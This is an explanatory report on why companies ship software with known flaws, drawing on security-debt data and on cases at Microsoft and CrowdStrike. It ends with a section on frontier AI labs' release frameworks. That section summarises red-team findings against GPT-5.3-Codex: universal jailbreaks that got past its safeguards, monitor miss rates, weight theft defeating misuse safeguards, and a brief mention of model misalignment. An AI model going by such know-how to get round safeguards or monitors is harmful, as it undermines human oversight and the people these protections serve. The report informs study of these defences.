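If every open flaw had the same chance of being fixed each month, regardless of age, half would remain after one half-life of 243 days and a quarter after 486 days. The table compares this constant decay with Veracode's findings for all flaws and for those in third-party components, which are code a company takes from someone else. Third-party flaws have a half-life of 358 days.

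| Still open after | All flaws, constant decay | All flaws, Veracode | Third-party, constant decay | Third-party, Veracode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 35% | 42% | 49% | 49% |
| 2 years | 12% | 28% | 24% | 31% |
| 5 years | 0.5% | 10% | 3% | 8% |

Teams close 58 percent of flaws in the first year, only a third of the remaining flaws in the second, and about 29 percent of what remains each year after that. After five years, about 20 times as many flaws are still open as there would be if the closure rate were constant. A flaw that isn't fixed early is therefore much more likely to stay open, and some flaws are effectively abandoned.

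Teams can abandon whole applications as well as single flaws. In Veracode's chart, the slowest tenth of applications close almost none of their flaws in a typical month. Some of these may be old programs that still run but have no assigned developers. A launch review can't help if a program will never have another release, because it won't be reviewed again.

Other flaws survive because fixing them could break something. A program may use a component that relies on a second, flawed component. Replacing the second can stop the first from working, so the team may also have to rewrite some of its own code. Third-party code accounts for only 9 percent of all security debt in Veracode's data but 66 percent of critical debt. A reviewer who examines only code written by the company's engineers would miss most of the worst old flaws.

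These survival figures also help determine a typical team's fix capacity. When new flaws arrive at a steady rate, fix capacity equals one divided by the average number of months a flaw stays open. A smooth curve through Veracode's figures, continued at the same slope beyond five years, gives an average of about 21 months, or a fix capacity just under 5 percent. A capacity of 10 percent would require an average of 10 months, but the average would be more than 12 even if teams had closed every flaw as early as the published figures allow. The median of 4.4 percent is therefore the better guide, and the 10 percent figure may be an average raised by a minority of very fast teams.

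### How old flaws weaken the gate

Suppose a company adopts a bug bar that blocks any release with a high-severity flaw, and then buys a scanner. On the first day the scanner finds 300 such flaws, some of them five years old. If the company enforced the rule literally, it would block every release, even one that fixed 20 of them. Within a week someone would propose limiting the check to flaws introduced since the last release.

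This is a sensible compromise, because a developer who changes the wording on a button shouldn't have to repair a payment system first, and a strict check on new code keeps the debt from growing. Veracode similarly advises companies with many new applications to fix high-risk flaws in new code before closing the task. But the backlog shrinks slowly. If a team with a backlog of 2,273 flaws stops half of its new ones before release, the backlog falls towards 1,136, and after 15 months it is still about 1,700.

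Under the compromise, a product passes the gate if it is no worse than its previous version. NASA made the same comparison with its damaged O-rings. Nobody has to sign off on the 300 old flaws, so they don't appear in the count of exceptions.

A new feature can make an old flaw much more dangerous without introducing a new flaw. In the earlier example, a team copied the flawed invoice code to build a page for pharmacy receipts, and its reviewer recognised the flaw. If the page had called the existing code instead of copying it, an automated check limited to new flaws might have reported nothing, even though the page would have let strangers read one another's prescriptions.

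The rule also gives teams a reason to delay testing. A serious flaw found by a penetration test the week before launch blocks the release, but if the team postpones the test until the week after launch, the same flaw counts as an old one and blocks nothing. Some of the people who told Checkmarx that they had found a flaw only after deployment may have been unlucky, but a company with this rule gives them no reason to test sooner.

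A company can close that loophole by counting a flaw as new when reviewers first learn of it, whichever release introduced it. It can also set a date after which severe, easily exploited flaws block a release regardless of age, and require the number of other old flaws to fall with each release. Following these rules takes engineering time. Veracode suggests reserving 10 to 15 percent of each sprint for old flaws, but a product manager under pressure will want that time for features.

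### If most flaws are never exploited

Product managers can reasonably object that a team that fixes everything spends most of its effort on flaws that would never have hurt anyone. Researchers who track attacks usually estimate that attackers exploit only a few percent of published vulnerabilities. In The IT Nerd, Darin Fredde of the security company Ridge Security commented on Chainguard's survey that an unpatched vulnerability doesn't automatically give an attacker a usable way in.

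The objection is right about long backlogs. A team that can fix 4.4 percent of its open flaws each month can close 44 out of 1,000. If 11.3 percent of the flaws are high-risk, as in Veracode's data, the team could clear all 113 in about three months by fixing nothing else, even with new ones arriving. The other 887 could wait. But 60 percent of organisations still have critical debt more than a year old, so many companies that postpone fixes aren't using the time they save to fix the flaws that matter most.

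The figure of a few percent is also based on lists of published vulnerabilities, which mainly cover products and components that many companies use. The invoice flaw in one company's website wouldn't be listed, so if an attacker exploits it, the incident may never enter the statistics.

A small share of flaws can cause a large share of breaches, because attackers choose the useful ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches found that 31 percent began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20 percent the year before. Researchers publish tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a year, so even if attackers exploit only a few percent, that is over a thousand, and one flaw in a popular product can let them into hundreds of companies.

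Evidence about flaws that companies knew of before launch is scarcer. The best available is Cloud Security Alliance's *Over 80% of Organizations that Miss 24-Hour Patch Window Report Security Incidents* (2026), a survey of more than 900 security professionals. Eighty percent of respondents reported at least one incident in live software in the past year, according to Security Boulevard's *Survey* (2026). Among those whose organisation had suffered such an incident, nearly half said it involved a flaw that someone had identified before release. The alliance ran the survey with Miggo Security, which sells temporary protection for unpatched software and so benefits from the finding, and people may judge a flaw's role differently after an incident. Still, the finding contradicts the idea that flaws known before launch are almost always harmless.

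A flaw can also become easier to exploit after a manager has accepted the risk. Help Net Security's *99.9% of fixable AI vulnerabilities remain unpatched* (2026) describes scans by the cloud-security company Orca of software packages used to build AI applications. In 2024, organisations often put off patching these packages because the flaws seemed difficult to exploit. That year, only 0.2 percent of Orca's alerts concerned a flaw with a publicly available exploit, a ready-made method of attack. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the share had risen to 50.1 percent by 2026.

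A public exploit doesn't prove that anyone has used it, and one exploit for a popular package could account for thousands of alerts. The 99.9 percent in the headline calls for even more caution, because if the scanner clears an alert once a team installs the patch, nearly all the remaining alerts will be unpatched. But the rise in public exploits is large enough to show that exceptions granted because a flaw is "hard to exploit" need an expiry date, like exceptions granted on any other ground.

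Attackers are also becoming faster. Checkmarx claims the average time to exploit a vulnerability fell from 840 days in 2018 to less than two days in 2026. With a half-life of 243 days, more than 99 percent of flaws would still be open after two days, so Veracode's nine-day improvement would make almost no difference against attackers that fast. Checkmarx expects AI to shorten the time further, and says Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, produced working exploits nearly 100 times as often as its predecessor.

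Checkmarx's later, less alarming assessment, *Fears of Advanced AI Attacks Haven’t Materialized, but There’s Still a Threat* (October 2026), reviewed incident data from Mandiant, Verizon and Microsoft and found that breaches still had familiar causes, including exploited vulnerabilities and stolen passwords. AI has made attackers faster without giving them a new kind of attack, but the added speed is still a problem for companies that launch products before patching them.

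## What investigations of breaches and failed releases found

Surveys show that companies often ship products with known flaws, but they can't show how the companies decided to. Investigators who examine a single failure can sometimes identify the check that should have caught the problem, the people who knew about it, and why they went ahead. Two of the four cases below concern products already in use, and the other two concern something new that a company was releasing or about to release.

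### The signing key that Microsoft didn't replace

In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators link to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts that investigated major incidents. Exchange Online is Microsoft's email service for organisations.

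When someone logs in to an online service, the service issues a token, a piece of data that proves who they are, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone who steals the key can forge tokens and log in as any user the key covers. The hackers had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts.

Companies limit this danger by rotating their keys, which means replacing them regularly so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft had automated rotation for business accounts but replaced consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process, it stopped rotating consumer keys altogether. It intended to move them to the automated system but hadn't done so by 2023, and it had no alert to tell staff that an active key was getting old. Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021 but put this off because of unforeseen problems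 in strengthening the consumer system.

A consumer key should not have given access to business accounts. Customers had asked for one place to look up the signing keys for both consumer and business accounts. Microsoft provided it but didn't adequately update the code that its own engineers and partners used to check tokens. As a result, some programs, including email, accepted tokens signed with either kind of key.

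Microsoft had decided to stop the rotation, but apparently didn't know that consumer keys could open business accounts. The board doesn't say who stopped the rotation or whether anyone formally accepted the risk. The pause was in effect an exception with no expiry date. The motive is easy to understand, since customers notice an outage within minutes, while an old key works as well as a new one until somebody steals it.

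According to the board, the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept rotating keys by hand, finished the automated system or set up an alert for old keys. That is probably right, but it doesn't prove that rotation would have stopped the hackers, because Microsoft never found out how or when they got the key. They were also inside Microsoft's network in 2021. If they stole the key then, rotation would have made it useless long before the attack, but if they could steal keys at any time, they would only have needed a newer one.

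A launch review would have been more likely to catch the second flaw. When Microsoft combined the two lists of keys, a reviewer could have asked whether a consumer key would now open a business account. Fixing that flaw would have protected the State Department and every other organisation, though not the personal accounts.

### How other cloud providers compared

The board also interviewed Microsoft's main competitors. In 2009 hackers broke into Google and more than two dozen other companies, in a campaign that investigators later connected to the same group. Google responded by rebuilding its login system. Where possible, it now records each token in a database when it issues one, so that a forged token has no matching record, and it rotates keys automatically. Amazon gives each user separate keys and signs each request so that the signature authorises only that action. Oracle gives each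 customer its own pair of keys. Any of these designs would have made it much harder for a thief with one stolen key to read every customer's email.

This comparison is the strongest part of the investigation because it shows that the missing protections were practical for companies of a similar size. However, the board relied on the competitors' own descriptions of their systems and did not investigate them as closely as it investigated Microsoft.

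The board concluded that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate" and needed an overhaul. It cited other evidence besides the stolen key. A customer, the State Department, had discovered the intrusion using detailed logs that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. In 2021 Microsoft had let an engineer from a newly acquired company connect a compromised laptop to its network. In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation for the theft. It soon realised that it had no evidence for a central part of that explanation, but did not correct the statement until March 2024.

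The board believed Microsoft had drifted from the principles of the 2002 Gates memo. It advised the company's leaders to consider putting new features aside until security had improved substantially. Joyce (2024), a member of the board, says in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that decisions that gave security a low priority were a root cause of the breach, but also credits Microsoft with significant work on its old systems.

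This case is good evidence of neglect but weak evidence of competitive pressure. The board warned that "financial or other go-to-market factors" must not undermine security, but it gave no example of a rival or a sales target influencing the decision to stop rotating the keys. The documented reason for that decision was the outage.

### The weakness Andrew Harris reported

The news organisation ProPublica investigated an earlier case at Microsoft in which the evidence of commercial pressure is much more direct. Andrew Harris worked on a Microsoft team that responded to attacks on the company's most sensitive customers. While studying a 2016 breach, he found a weakness in Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), a program that lets employees sign in once and then use nearly all their work software.

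AD FS runs on a customer's own server and signs tokens that the customer's cloud services accept. An intruder who reached that server could copy the signing key, forge a token for any employee and enter the cloud services. The login would look ordinary in the logs. In 2018 Harris and a colleague realised that a forged token also bypassed multifactor authentication, which adds a login step such as entering a code from a phone.

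In this case, Microsoft failed to fix a product that millions of people already used, so no launch review was involved. The relevant check was the Microsoft Security Response Center, which decides which reported vulnerabilities the company needs to fix. It declined to act on Harris's report because an attacker would first have to break into the customer's own server. Its staff considered that server the "security boundary" and didn't count the later move into the cloud as crossing it.

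The centre had no formal definition of a security boundary at the time, yet it used the term so often to reject reports that outside researchers printed T-shirts making fun of it. It had published a definition by 2018, but Harris's finding still didn't qualify, so the missing definition wasn't the only obstacle.

Workload also affected the centre's decisions. Former employees said it received hundreds or even thousands of reports a month and never had enough staff. Dustin Childs, who used to work there, said the shortage got staff into the habit of looking for a way to mark each case "won't fix". Staff often told researchers that the next version of the product would solve the problem, although that version could be years away.

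### A business decision

Harris then went to the team that managed Microsoft's sign-in products. He proposed that, until Microsoft had a permanent fix, it should advise customers to turn off "seamless" single sign-on, the feature that let them reach the cloud without logging in again. By his account, the product manager, Mark Morowczynski, agreed that the weakness was serious but objected to the advice for several reasons:

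- A public warning would tell attackers about the weakness.
- US government employees had to log in with smart cards, which would no longer work for cloud services.
- Upsetting the government could cost Microsoft a Pentagon cloud contract worth billions of dollars.
- Microsoft would lose an advantage over Okta, a rival whose customers had to sign in twice.

A careful reviewer might also raise the first two objections. The last two concern Microsoft's sales. Harris recalled Morowczynski telling him that the choice was "a business decision, not a technical one". Nick DiCola, Harris's supervisor at the time, said the race for the cloud market drove product teams' decisions, because customers tend to stay with the product they first buy. This is the switching cost that Anderson identified in 2001 as a reason to ship early.

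Personal incentives added to the pressure. Nate Warfield, who worked at the response centre for four years, said that people in Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, earned promotions for releasing new features, not for fixing security bugs. At the time, Azure was trying to catch up with Amazon.

Harris kept raising the issue until he left in August 2020. He made one of his last appeals to Bharat Shah, a vice president who ran the cloud security division and also oversaw the response centre. The Final Security Review had a process for escalating such disputes, but Harris said he had no one independent to turn to.

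### Would the advice have stopped the attackers?

Four months after Harris left, investigators revealed one of the largest espionage campaigns ever against the US government. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network management software. Once inside a customer's network, they could use other weaknesses, including the one in AD FS, to reach email and data in the cloud. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off seamless single sign-on, as Harris had proposed three years earlier. It began offering a long-term replacement in 2022.

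Following Harris's advice in 2017 would not have kept the hackers out of customers' networks. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Congress that the hackers had used the AD FS weakness in 15 percent of the 60 cases the company had identified, though he acknowledged other victims. The advice would also have helped only the customers who followed it. New York's police department did so after Harris warned it privately, but federal agencies would have found the change much more disruptive. Even so, a warning would have let each agency weigh the disruption against the danger, instead of leaving the decision to Microsoft, which wanted the agency's business.

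Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. It said that its assessment had gone through multiple reviews and "was aligned with the industry consensus", and that it considers disruption to customers and how easily attackers could exploit a flaw. The claim of consensus has some support. A researcher at CyberArk, the security company that published the weakness in 2017, recalled that experts at other firms had asked what the big deal was.

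Harris now works for CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft, and neither Morowczynski nor his director responded to ProPublica. But three former colleagues remembered Harris complaining at the time that the product team wouldn't act, and a New York police official confirmed meeting with Harris. Other former employees said that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had made clear how much the company needed the Pentagon contract. The evidence is strong that Harris reported the weakness and that the product team refused his proposal. The claim that Okta and the contract influenced the refusal depends mostly on his memory of one conversation.

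### CrowdStrike's faster route to customers

On 19 July 2024 an update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals and emergency call centres. CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, places a program called a sensor on each customer's computer to detect attacks. The company sent out two kinds of update, which went through very different checks:

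| | Sensor software | Content updates, before the outage |
|---|---|---|
| What they change | The program itself | What the program looks for |
| How often | Less frequently | 10 to 12 times a day |
| Main checks | Automated and manual tests, including stress tests | An automated validator, with a stress test only when a new template was introduced |
| Who received them first | CrowdStrike's staff, then early adopters | All customers at once |
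| Could customers wait? | Yes, by staying one or two versions behind | No |

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch introduced in February 2024. A new template for detecting attacks listed 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. At first this did no harm, because each content update accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never read it. The update on 19 July required a specific value, and the sensor read past the end of its list. Because the sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer. The validator also expected 21 inputs, so it had approved the update.

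CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company relied on a stress test from March, the validator's approval and the success of earlier updates using the same template. None of the four earlier updates could have revealed the fault, because none made the sensor read the missing input, so their success was evidence only about the conditions they had tested.

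There is no sign that anyone at CrowdStrike knew about the mismatch, but the general danger was familiar. At a U.S. House subcommittee hearing in September 2024, Eric Swalwell, the panel's senior Democrat, pointed out that the security company Symantec had crashed customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007. After that failure, Symantec began releasing its updates in stages.

CrowdStrike already released its sensor software in stages, and doing the same with content updates would almost certainly have prevented most of the damage. If the update had gone to 1 percent of the affected computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. If it had gone only to CrowdStrike's own staff, customers might never have noticed a problem. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of a company not using an existing check that would have worked.

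The update did not go through the stronger check because CrowdStrike classified content updates as configuration data, not code, although both could crash a computer. Adam Meyers, the CrowdStrike executive who testified, said the company was "now treating the content updates as code", according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*. The company also added tests for every input, began releasing content updates in stages and let customers choose when to receive them.

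### Was CrowdStrike rushing to beat rivals or attackers?

CrowdStrike had a good reason to send these updates quickly, because each one helped customers detect new attacks. Customers can now choose to delay an update, which makes their computers less likely to crash but leaves them without the latest protection for longer. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *Congress grills CrowdStrike about multibillion-dollar July tech outage* reports that the company presented the outage as a result of trying to respond quickly to threats.

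Semafor's *Ex-CrowdStrike employees detail rising technical errors before July outage* draws on interviews with 24 former employees, most of whom said executives put speed ahead of quality. A former senior manager said the company had allowed two months to build a cloud security service that would normally take a year. Three of the 24 disagreed with the others. CrowdStrike denied rushing the service and blamed "disgruntled former employees" for much of the reporting. Nobody has connected these complaints to the July update, so they are evidence about the company's general habits rather than the cause of the outage.

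The outage also shows how hard it is to measure the share of a loss borne by the company that caused it. According to Semafor, the outage cost Fortune 500 companies as much as $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike lost about $60 million in deals it had expected to close that quarter, about 1 percent of its customers' losses. But its stock-market value fell by more than $21 billion, nearly four times those losses. Neither figure establishes CrowdStrike's eventual loss, because its share price could recover and lawsuits could add to its costs. But if executives expect a fall in value that large, they have a much stronger reason to test updates than the lost deals suggest.

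### Recall

Outside researchers can sometimes catch a problem before a product reaches customers. On 20 May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes a picture of the screen every few seconds so that users can search what they have seen. It was due to ship on a new line of PCs on 18 June. Less than three weeks before the announcement, Nadella had told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority.

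Recall stored text from its screenshots in a database on the user's computer. Willison (2024) observed that an attacker could now find a huge amount of valuable information in one file. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who used to work for Microsoft, tested the feature with ordinary data-stealing malware. Microsoft's security software detected the malware but reacted too slowly. Other researchers published a tool that extracted and displayed Recall's data, according to The Record's *Microsoft shelves Recall feature release after security uproar*.

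On 7 June Microsoft announced that Recall would be off by default and that its stored screenshots would stay encrypted until the user authenticated. Six days later, Microsoft removed Recall from the launch (*Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs*, 2024). Smith testified to Congress about the Exchange Online intrusion the same day.

It is less clear what Microsoft's own reviewers had done. The Security Development Lifecycle required threat modelling and a design review for every product, and in either one reviewers should have asked what malware could do with a searchable record of everything on the screen. Analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2024) said Recall had apparently skipped security review, but they were judging from outside. The Verge, quoted by the technology writer Siegler, reported that Microsoft had developed Recall in secret and had not tested it publicly with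 Windows Insiders, the volunteers who try early versions. It also reported that Microsoft had found some of the security problems itself and had been working on changes.

If that report is right, Microsoft knew about some of the flaws and still planned to launch in June. Its reviewers may have lacked the power to delay the feature, or the company may have expected to finish the changes in time. Secrecy probably made matters worse by reducing the number of people who could object. The accounts describe a fixed launch date but no discussion of competitors, so we can only guess whether the race to sell AI products caused the haste.

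The researchers' intervention kept the original version of Recall from general release. Windows Insiders received a preview in November 2024, according to Microsoft's *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024), and a wider release began in April 2025, according to ITPro's *Third time lucky?*. By then Beaumont saw security improvements, but applications still had no way to opt out of being recorded. He also complained that nobody had published independent research on Recall for almost a year, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Microsoft Is Bringing Recall Back to Windows*.

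Outsiders could check Recall's security because they could run it on their own computers, but they had no similar way to discover that Microsoft had stopped replacing its signing keys.

### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft started a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023 and expanded it after the board's report. Microsoft's *September 2024 progress report* (2024) says the company had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the work. Several of the programme's changes address causes that the board or former employees had identified.

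The company made security part of every employee's performance review and tied some of its senior leaders' pay to it. These changes respond directly to the complaint that only new features earned promotions. How much difference they make depends on how much pay is at stake, and Smith couldn't give specifics when members of Congress asked him in June 2024 how the bonuses would work.

Microsoft also appointed deputy chief information security officers for its engineering divisions and for company-wide security functions. They sit on a council that reports on risk to the chief information security officer, and senior leaders review the programme's progress every week. However, the engineering deputies report into their own divisions, so they may answer to managers responsible for launch dates.

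The engineering changes are easier to check against the board's findings. By September 2024 Microsoft had automated the rotation of signing keys for consumer and business accounts in its public and US government clouds, and had moved the keys into specialised hardware that makes them hard to copy. It used a standard method to check 73 percent of the tokens that its business login system issued for Microsoft's own applications. It also had a system for detecting forged tokens in limited use.

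These figures come from Microsoft and measure completed work. They don't show whether a security officer can now stop a launch that a division head wants. Recall's long delay is encouraging, but Microsoft decided on it after weeks of public criticism, so it is weak evidence of what happens when a reviewer objects in private.

Later events don't settle the question either. In July 2025 hackers broke into organisations' SharePoint servers, which store and share documents, through flaws that Microsoft's patches earlier that month had only partly fixed. The failure was serious, but a company with so many products would probably have some serious flaws even with excellent reviews. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which had called for the reforms, never reported on whether they worked, because the US government dismissed its members in January 2025.

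### How much was due to competition?

Only the AD FS case includes testimony that a manager weighed a named rival and a particular contract against a security fix. Competition may have mattered in the other three, but the documented causes are an outage and unfinished work in one, a misclassified update in another, and a secret project with a fixed date in the third.

Competition could still have played a part, despite the missing evidence. Microsoft left its automated key system unfinished for at least two years while its engineers worked on other things. If managers kept assigning them to new features because Amazon was ahead, the records may contain only ordinary schedules that don't mention Amazon.

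The board's comparison, however, is evidence against blaming competition alone. Amazon and Google sold cloud services in the same market and still had protections that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft may have taken more risks because it was behind Amazon, as trailing players tended to do in the race experiment described earlier, but Google's cloud business was smaller still, and Google had rebuilt its login system anyway. The 2009 attack on Google's own systems probably influenced that decision more than its market position did.

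### The trouble with studying failures

Investigators usually start after a failure and look for a lapse that could explain it. They nearly always find one, because most large companies have many. Suppose three-quarters of products had a comparable lapse, and lapses had no effect on failure. An investigator who examined four unrelated failures would still find a lapse in all four about 32 percent of the time (0.75⁴). To learn whether a lapse makes failure more likely, the investigator also needs to know how often it occurs in products that never fail.

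Knowing the outcome also makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. If Microsoft's response centre received 1,000 reports a month, it received about 36,000 in the three years between Harris's proposal and the discovery of the SolarWinds attack. Harris's report now looks like the one that mattered most, but in 2017 the centre's staff had to pick it out from the others, many of which probably came from people who were just as certain.

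Evidence from before a failure helps rule out hindsight. Harris posted a warning about AD FS on LinkedIn in 2019, and New York's police changed their system after he spoke to them, so his concern didn't come from hindsight. Former CrowdStrike employees spoke of a culture of haste only two months after the outage, so hindsight could have influenced their accounts, even if some had complained at the time.

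Who conducts an investigation also affects which questions it answers. CrowdStrike wrote its own root cause analysis, which is detailed and convincing about the missing input. Its only finding about staged releases is that each content update should have one. It doesn't explain who decided these updates could go to every customer at once, or whether anyone objected. The review board asked more about management because it was independent, though it still depended on Microsoft for much of the evidence.

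Successful reviews are even harder to study. If a reviewer holds back a dangerous product and the team fixes it, there is no breach to investigate, and the company has little reason to publicise the flaw. Outsiders therefore see very few of the launches that reviews stopped, although they see many that reviews failed to stop. They also can't see how often reviews delayed safe products, which is what product managers complain about.

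A company could correct for some of this with its own records. It could randomly select 100 past exceptions and 100 refusals, then ask experienced reviewers to judge each request after seeing only the information available at the time. They might find that the company approved many requests it should have refused and was lucky, or refused many it could safely have approved. This would require complete records of who asked for each exception and why. Microsoft and CrowdStrike have not published such records for the decisions described here.

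## How frontier AI labs decide whether to release a model

Frontier labs publish more about their release decisions than most software companies do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a public policy that sets out which model capabilities require which safeguards before release. With most new models they also publish a system card or model card, which describes the tests and their results. Outsiders can compare the framework with the card to judge whether a lab followed its own rules, as far as the lab's account allows.

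### From test scores to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out step by step how the company decides whether to release a model. It covers three capabilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

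1. OpenAI sets capability thresholds in advance. A model at the "High" threshold would significantly increase an existing danger, for example by helping someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. A model at the "Critical" threshold would create a new kind of danger.
2. Before release, staff run automated evaluations. Each has a score that OpenAI has chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have crossed a threshold. Staff test a version that rarely refuses requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do.
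3. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. It judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for slower tests, such as trials with human experts.
4. If the model has crossed one, staff write a report on each way it could cause severe harm, the safeguards against it, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk.
5. The group recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.
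6. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive has designated, makes the go/no-go decision.

OpenAI's main release criterion is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This is harder to check than a bug bar because it has no numerical threshold. OpenAI's earlier rule sounded simpler. Fortune (2025) reports that, until April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release any model above "medium risk". It used to rerun its capability tests with the model's safeguards in place, a method it now calls flawed. That criticism is reasonable, since a model that refuses every test question gets a low score even if a determined user could persuade it to answer. But the new rules don't state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review, concludes for this reason that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

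In May 2026, OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European rules. It states the criterion more firmly: OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels without further safeguards that reduce the risk. But it refers readers to the 2025 framework for details of who decides, so the same executive mostly judges what is acceptable.

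### Who can stop a launch

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises company leaders, who appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair. The leaders can also make decisions without it, since the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Microsoft's security advisors had more formal power, because only senior executives could overrule their refusal.

One argument for OpenAI's rule is that a committee that can delay a decision indefinitely could also delay an urgent one to restrict a dangerous model. OpenAI's board can also reverse the chief executive's decision, but it has to learn of a problem and act in time, and the launch goes ahead if it does nothing.

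Anthropic's policy used to divide the release decision between the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job was to make sure the company followed it. Of the three labs' arrangements, this probably came closest to giving a reviewer the power to block a launch. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, early versions of the policy also committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, a commitment it dropped in February 2026.

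Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now relies heavily on Risk Reports, in which the company describes its models' dangers and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify them. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Under the recommendations, a developer must make a "strong argument" that its models are safe, and Anthropic admits that companies may disagree widely about what counts as one.

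Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. Since April 2026, it has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). These powers should improve the evidence, but they don't let the trust stop a launch.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has similar thresholds, called critical capability levels. In its 2025 versions, a model that reached one needed a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk was acceptable. A corporate governance body had to find the argument adequate before general release. It is harder for one executive to overrule a committee than to overrule a lone reviewer, but the committee's members still work for the company that wants to launch.

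### Theft and misuse

Labs use the word "security" for two aims. One is to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The other is to stop customers from using the model to cause harm.

OpenAI requires protection against theft while it is still developing a High-capability model, because the model could be stolen before launch. These protections include encryption, access limits and staff monitoring. Safeguards against misuse have to be ready before outside release. They include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, scanning conversations, banning accounts and checking customers' identities.

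A thief can run a stolen model without the misuse scanner and retrain it to stop refusing, so theft can defeat most of the safeguards against misuse. But even perfect protection against theft doesn't stop a paying customer from tricking the public version into helping with an attack. Outsiders who read that a lab has "strengthened security" therefore need to know whether it means protection against theft or against misuse.

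The public evidence is much better on misuse than on theft of model weights. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards against misuse at length but covers theft in two short paragraphs. Those paragraphs refer to the weights behind ChatGPT agent, a product from July 2025, so OpenAI probably copied them from an earlier card. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed description of the security measures would help a thief, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to notice if those measures become weaker.

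### Less time to test

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the work, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. One person who tested GPT-4, released in 2023, had been given six months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it was confident in its methods. The same month METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, wrote that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores.

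Six months of testing may have been unusual even in 2023, and OpenAI now releases models far more often, so each may need less new testing. The report also relied on anonymous sources. But METR described the same problem on the record, saying that testers with too little time tend to underestimate a model.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. For GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, outside testers spent 3,526 hours attacking OpenAI's conversation monitor between December 2025 and January 2026. That is about 20 months of full-time work for one person. Calendar time alone doesn't measure that effort, since a lab can hire more testers. However, these testers used earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2-thinking and ending with GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI thought the newer model was unlikely to change the results significantly.

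Adding testers can't shorten every test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours. If a model can usefully work on one problem for a week, a proper test of that ability takes at least a week. Tests therefore need to run longer as models improve, even though competition gives labs a reason to shorten them.

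In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval between evaluations to six months, arguing that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The delay was minor and the argument is sensible, but a company that relaxed its rules whenever it broke them would always appear to comply.

### Known weaknesses at launch

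OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex with weaknesses that its testers had already found. Some testers looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a model's safeguards on many different forbidden requests. In 1,375 hours, they found six that worked on every test request and 14 that worked on most. Other testers found 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have.

OpenAI judged that the jailbreaks were "not blocking" and said it would fix them, but the system card gives no deadline. In software terms, the model passed with exceptions, and the compensating controls were the other layers of protection, including account bans and identity checks.

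On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitor caught 77.8 percent of the risky prompts and 88.8 percent of the risky answers, but about three-quarters of the answers it flagged were false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that false alarms could delay the discovery of a real attacker.

The Safety Advisory Group nevertheless found the safeguards sufficient. It may have been right, because attackers would have had to get past several layers at once. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these numbers, since few software companies publish figures on their own exceptions.

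### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the model on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having High hacking capability. Under the framework, that rating requires protection against theft and misuse. If the company uses the model on a large scale internally, the rating also requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its makers didn't intend.

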